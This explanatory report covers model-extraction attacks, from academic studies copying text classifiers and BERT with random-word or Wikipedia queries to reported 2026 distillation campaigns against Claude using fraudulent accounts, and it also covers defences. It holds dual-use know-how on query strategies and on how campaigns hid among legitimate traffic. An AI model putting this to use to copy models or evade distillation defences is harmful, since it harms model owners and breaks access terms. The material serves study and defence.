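For models that classify text, the query sources rank much as they do for images. Text of the kind the victim model was built for works best, followed by unrelated natural text and then random words. The evidence is weaker for models that write text, such as chatbots. Much of it comes from reports of copying campaigns, which describe the prompts people sent but do not compare sources.

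### Random words and Wikipedia text

In the ActiveThief study, Pal and colleagues also copied three text classifiers. Two classified film reviews as positive or negative, one from single sentences and the other from full reviews. The third sorted news stories into four topics. All three returned only top-1 labels. The researchers used 89,000 samples of Wikipedia text from WikiText-2 as the thief dataset, and also tried 100,000 sequences of random words.

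The table shows the study's text and image results side by side. The last two columns give chance-corrected ratios, calculated with 100% agreement in place of the victim's score and with chance set to one divided by the number of classes.

| Task | Classes | Agreement, natural data | Agreement, noise | Corrected, natural data | Corrected, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentences | 2 | 86.21% | 75.79% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
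| Film reviews, full length | 2 | 86.38% | 53.23% | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| News topics | 4 | 90.07% | 35.50% | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.54% | 20.56% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 84.99% | 10.62% | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 93.68% | 45.53% | 0.94 | 0.44 |

Most of the apparent advantage of noise in text over images comes from the small number of classes in the text tasks. The 53.23% for full reviews is barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. After correcting for chance, only the result for the single-sentence task stands out.

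This is probably because a random word still has meaning, unlike a random pixel. If a short string of random words contains "dreadful", a sentiment classifier may well label it negative, and the copy learns something about that word. In a string as long as a full review, positive and negative words would tend to cancel out, so the victim might give nearly every string the same label. Pal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

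Choosing queries carefully worked more reliably for text than for images. Uncertainty selection beat random selection in 14 of 15 comparisons for text and nine of 15 for images. The gains for text were still modest. With 30,000 queries, the best strategy added 1.6 to 3.7 points, and sending the whole collection added another 2.3 to 3.5.

### Copying BERT with nonsense

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) tested random words on harder tasks. BERT is a language model that Google pretrained on a large amount of text and released publicly. Developers at the time commonly adapted it to a single task, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The victims and the copies started from the same public BERT weights.

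The four tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, finding a question's answer in a paragraph, and answering yes-or-no questions about a paragraph. The attacker sent either random words or text from Wikipedia.

The random queries had some structure to suit each task. For the sentence-pair task, the researchers made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. For the question tasks, they drew words from the paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. They used the same methods to turn Wikipedia text into sentence pairs and questions.

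The table gives accuracy, except for finding answers, where the score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Sentence pairs | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding answers | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
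| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | not reported | 72.7% |

The copies are surprisingly good for models that never saw a real example of their task, but the yes-or-no result is weaker than it looks because always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%. The chance-corrected ratio is only 0.34 with 9,427 queries and 0.76 with fifty times as many.

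Wikipedia text had the largest advantage over random words when there were few queries. With a tenth of the queries in the table, it scored 9 to 14 points higher on the first three tasks. With ten times as many queries as in the table, it scored 1 to 4 points higher.

Real examples of the task were usually far more efficient than either. A BERT model trained on about 39,000 real sentence pairs with correct labels reached 81.9%, while a copy trained on 3.9 million Wikipedia queries reached 79.3%. The advantage was smaller for question answering, where about 8,800 real questions gave a score of 84.1 and 87,599 Wikipedia queries gave 86.1.

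These comparisons mix correct labels with the victim's answers. To avoid this, Krishna and colleagues trained QANet, a small question-answering network without BERT's pretraining, on the victim's answers to all three kinds of query. They ran it with and without GloVe, a public set of vectors that represent the meanings of individual words.

| Source of questions | F1, with word vectors | F1, without word vectors |
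|---|---|---|
| Original training questions | 79.5 | 70.3 |
| Wikipedia text | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Random words | 55.9 | 43.2 |

The order is the same in both columns. Correct labels for the original questions gave almost the same scores as the victim's labels did (79.6 and 70.6 with correct labels). This fits Shafran and colleagues' finding that an attacker with enough in-domain data gains little from the victim except labels.

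Pretraining also mattered as much as it did for images. QANet with word vectors scored 20.6 points lower when Wikipedia queries replaced the original questions, whereas the BERT copy scored only 4.5 points below its victim. XLNet, a stronger pretrained model, did better than the BERT copy, scoring 89.2 with Wikipedia queries even though the victim was a BERT model. But pretraining isn't always necessary, since the copies in the ActiveThief experiments learned their word vectors from scratch and still reached 86% to 90% agreement, probably because individual words reveal much of a text's topic or sentiment.

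Krishna and colleagues also investigated why nonsense queries work. They trained five victims on the same question-answering data, changing only the random starting point. The victims' answers to real test questions had an average overlap of 90.4 F1, but the overlap fell to 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. A victim's answers to nonsense therefore depend heavily on its random starting point. When the researchers picked the queries on which the five victims agreed most, the copies improved considerably. This supports the explanation from image classifiers that unrelated queries help only to the extent that the victim's answers to them are related to its answers within its domain. An attacker with access to only one victim cannot measure this agreement directly.

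People could make little sense of even the nonsense questions on which all five victim models agreed. Three annotators gave the same answer as the models to 22% or 23% of these questions, compared with 77% for real questions.

A victim model that can decline to answer is harder to copy this way. In a version of the task that allowed "no answer", the victim returned it for 97.2% of the random-word queries and 78.6% of the Wikipedia queries. On questions that did have an answer, the copy trained on random-word queries scored 26.6 F1 and the copy trained on Wikipedia queries scored 67.6, compared with 82.1 for the victim.

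Unrelated text is also easy to recognise. A classifier trained to separate real queries from Wikipedia-based ones was about 99% accurate, and it did equally well on random words. Krishna and colleagues caution that an attacker could adapt the queries to fool the classifier, and that it would not help if real queries are easy to collect.

Generated text also works less well than real examples. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 write the queries, the copies were somewhat less accurate than those made with the victims' own data.

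### What changes when the victim writes text

A classifier's top-1 answer is a single label, but a chatbot's answer can run to hundreds of words. The usual way to train on such answers is supervised fine-tuning, in which the copy learns to predict each word of the victim's answer from the prompt and the words before it:

loss = − Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th word of the victim's answer, and q is the copy's probability for that word. (In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.) A 500-word answer provides 500 labels, each chosen from a vocabulary of many thousands. One query can therefore provide far more training information than a query to a bird classifier, even though the victim returns no probabilities.

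It is also less clear for language models which queries are related to the task. A chatbot can write code, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, so whether a prompt is in-domain depends on which skill the attacker wants to copy. A request to fix a program, for example, is in-domain for coding but out-of-domain for legal writing. Accuracy and agreement are also harder to measure, because there is no single test set and two good answers may share few words.

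### The prompts in reported campaigns

In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published several accounts of what it calls illicit distillation, the unauthorised use of Claude's answers to train other companies' models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, generated over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

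Anthropic reports that these prompts concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as coding, reasoning and using software tools, and that their structure was highly repetitive. Its example is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times.

That doesn't necessarily contradict the image experiments, in which varied queries worked better than repetitive ones, because prompts that repeat the same instructions can still introduce many different problems. Anthropic's account doesn't show how varied the problems were.

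In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), also describe prompts chosen by skill. They say that six named companies queried versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They list legal work, question answering and creative writing among the skills DeepSeek targeted, and mathematics and software engineering among those Moonshot targeted. The companies also tried to take the best abilities of each model, whereas in the image studies the attacker nearly always copies one victim model at a time.

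The advisory dates DeepSeek's R1 model to early 2025, but says that the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The original R1 cannot have been trained on data from GPT-5.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more detail about where the prompts came from and attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese companies.

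| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Prompts, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Software engineering and long tasks carried out in many steps |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Include its own customers' requests, forwarded to Claude |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Include its own customers' requests, forwarded to Claude |
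| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Mostly requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Its customers' earlier conversations, replayed to Claude |
| SenseTime | not given | not given | Conversations between other people and Claude, bought from data vendors |
| MiniMax | not given | not given | Probably requests from users of a resale service it controlled |

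Real users' requests are the closest equivalent of in-domain photographs. They cover what people want from a chatbot, and a company that runs one receives them without writing them itself. Some of the prompts were synthetic. Anthropic says Xiaomi also had Claude write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model, and that Zhipu built security exercises from public datasets. Neither of Anthropic's reports describes a campaign based on random words or text unrelated to the skills being copied.

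The disclosures show which prompts the companies preferred, but they cannot establish which worked best because they contain no comparison that changes only the source of the prompts. The total numbers of exchanges are also a poor measure of thief dataset size, because the companies used some exchanges to serve customers, grade other models' answers or clean data.

Anthropic reports one result that resembles learning from unrelated images. In its own research, a model distilled from a leading model gained abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning ability, which improves performance on almost every task. It gives no figures, and the distilled model may already have had much of the relevant knowledge from its own pretraining.

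The content of the answers matters as well as the choice of prompts. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports a test in which Anthropic trained models on either the full reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 writes before its final answer or summaries of it. The model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Copies of image classifiers likewise learn more from fuller answers, in their case probability vectors rather than top-1 labels. Without the student's score before this training, it is unclear how much of either result came from Claude.

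The companies' responsibility is disputed. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes China's Ministry of Commerce, which calls the US allegations groundless and distillation a common and neutral technique. The exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic says it identified the companies from technical records such as network addresses and account data, and that industry partners confirmed some of the identifications.

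Anthropic relied on such records partly because the prompts themselves can look harmless. When a customer's genuine request is forwarded to Claude, its wording may reveal nothing about the plan to train on the answer. The owner of an image classifier has the same difficulty with in-domain photographs. Repetition across many accounts can reveal a campaign, but Anthropic found that one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation prompts with unrelated customers' requests.

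Some newer defences therefore make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic now shows summaries instead of Claude's full reasoning and blocks attempts to extract the original. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods have cut data collection by about 90% to 99%. According to 许, the classifiers that block these attempts wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.
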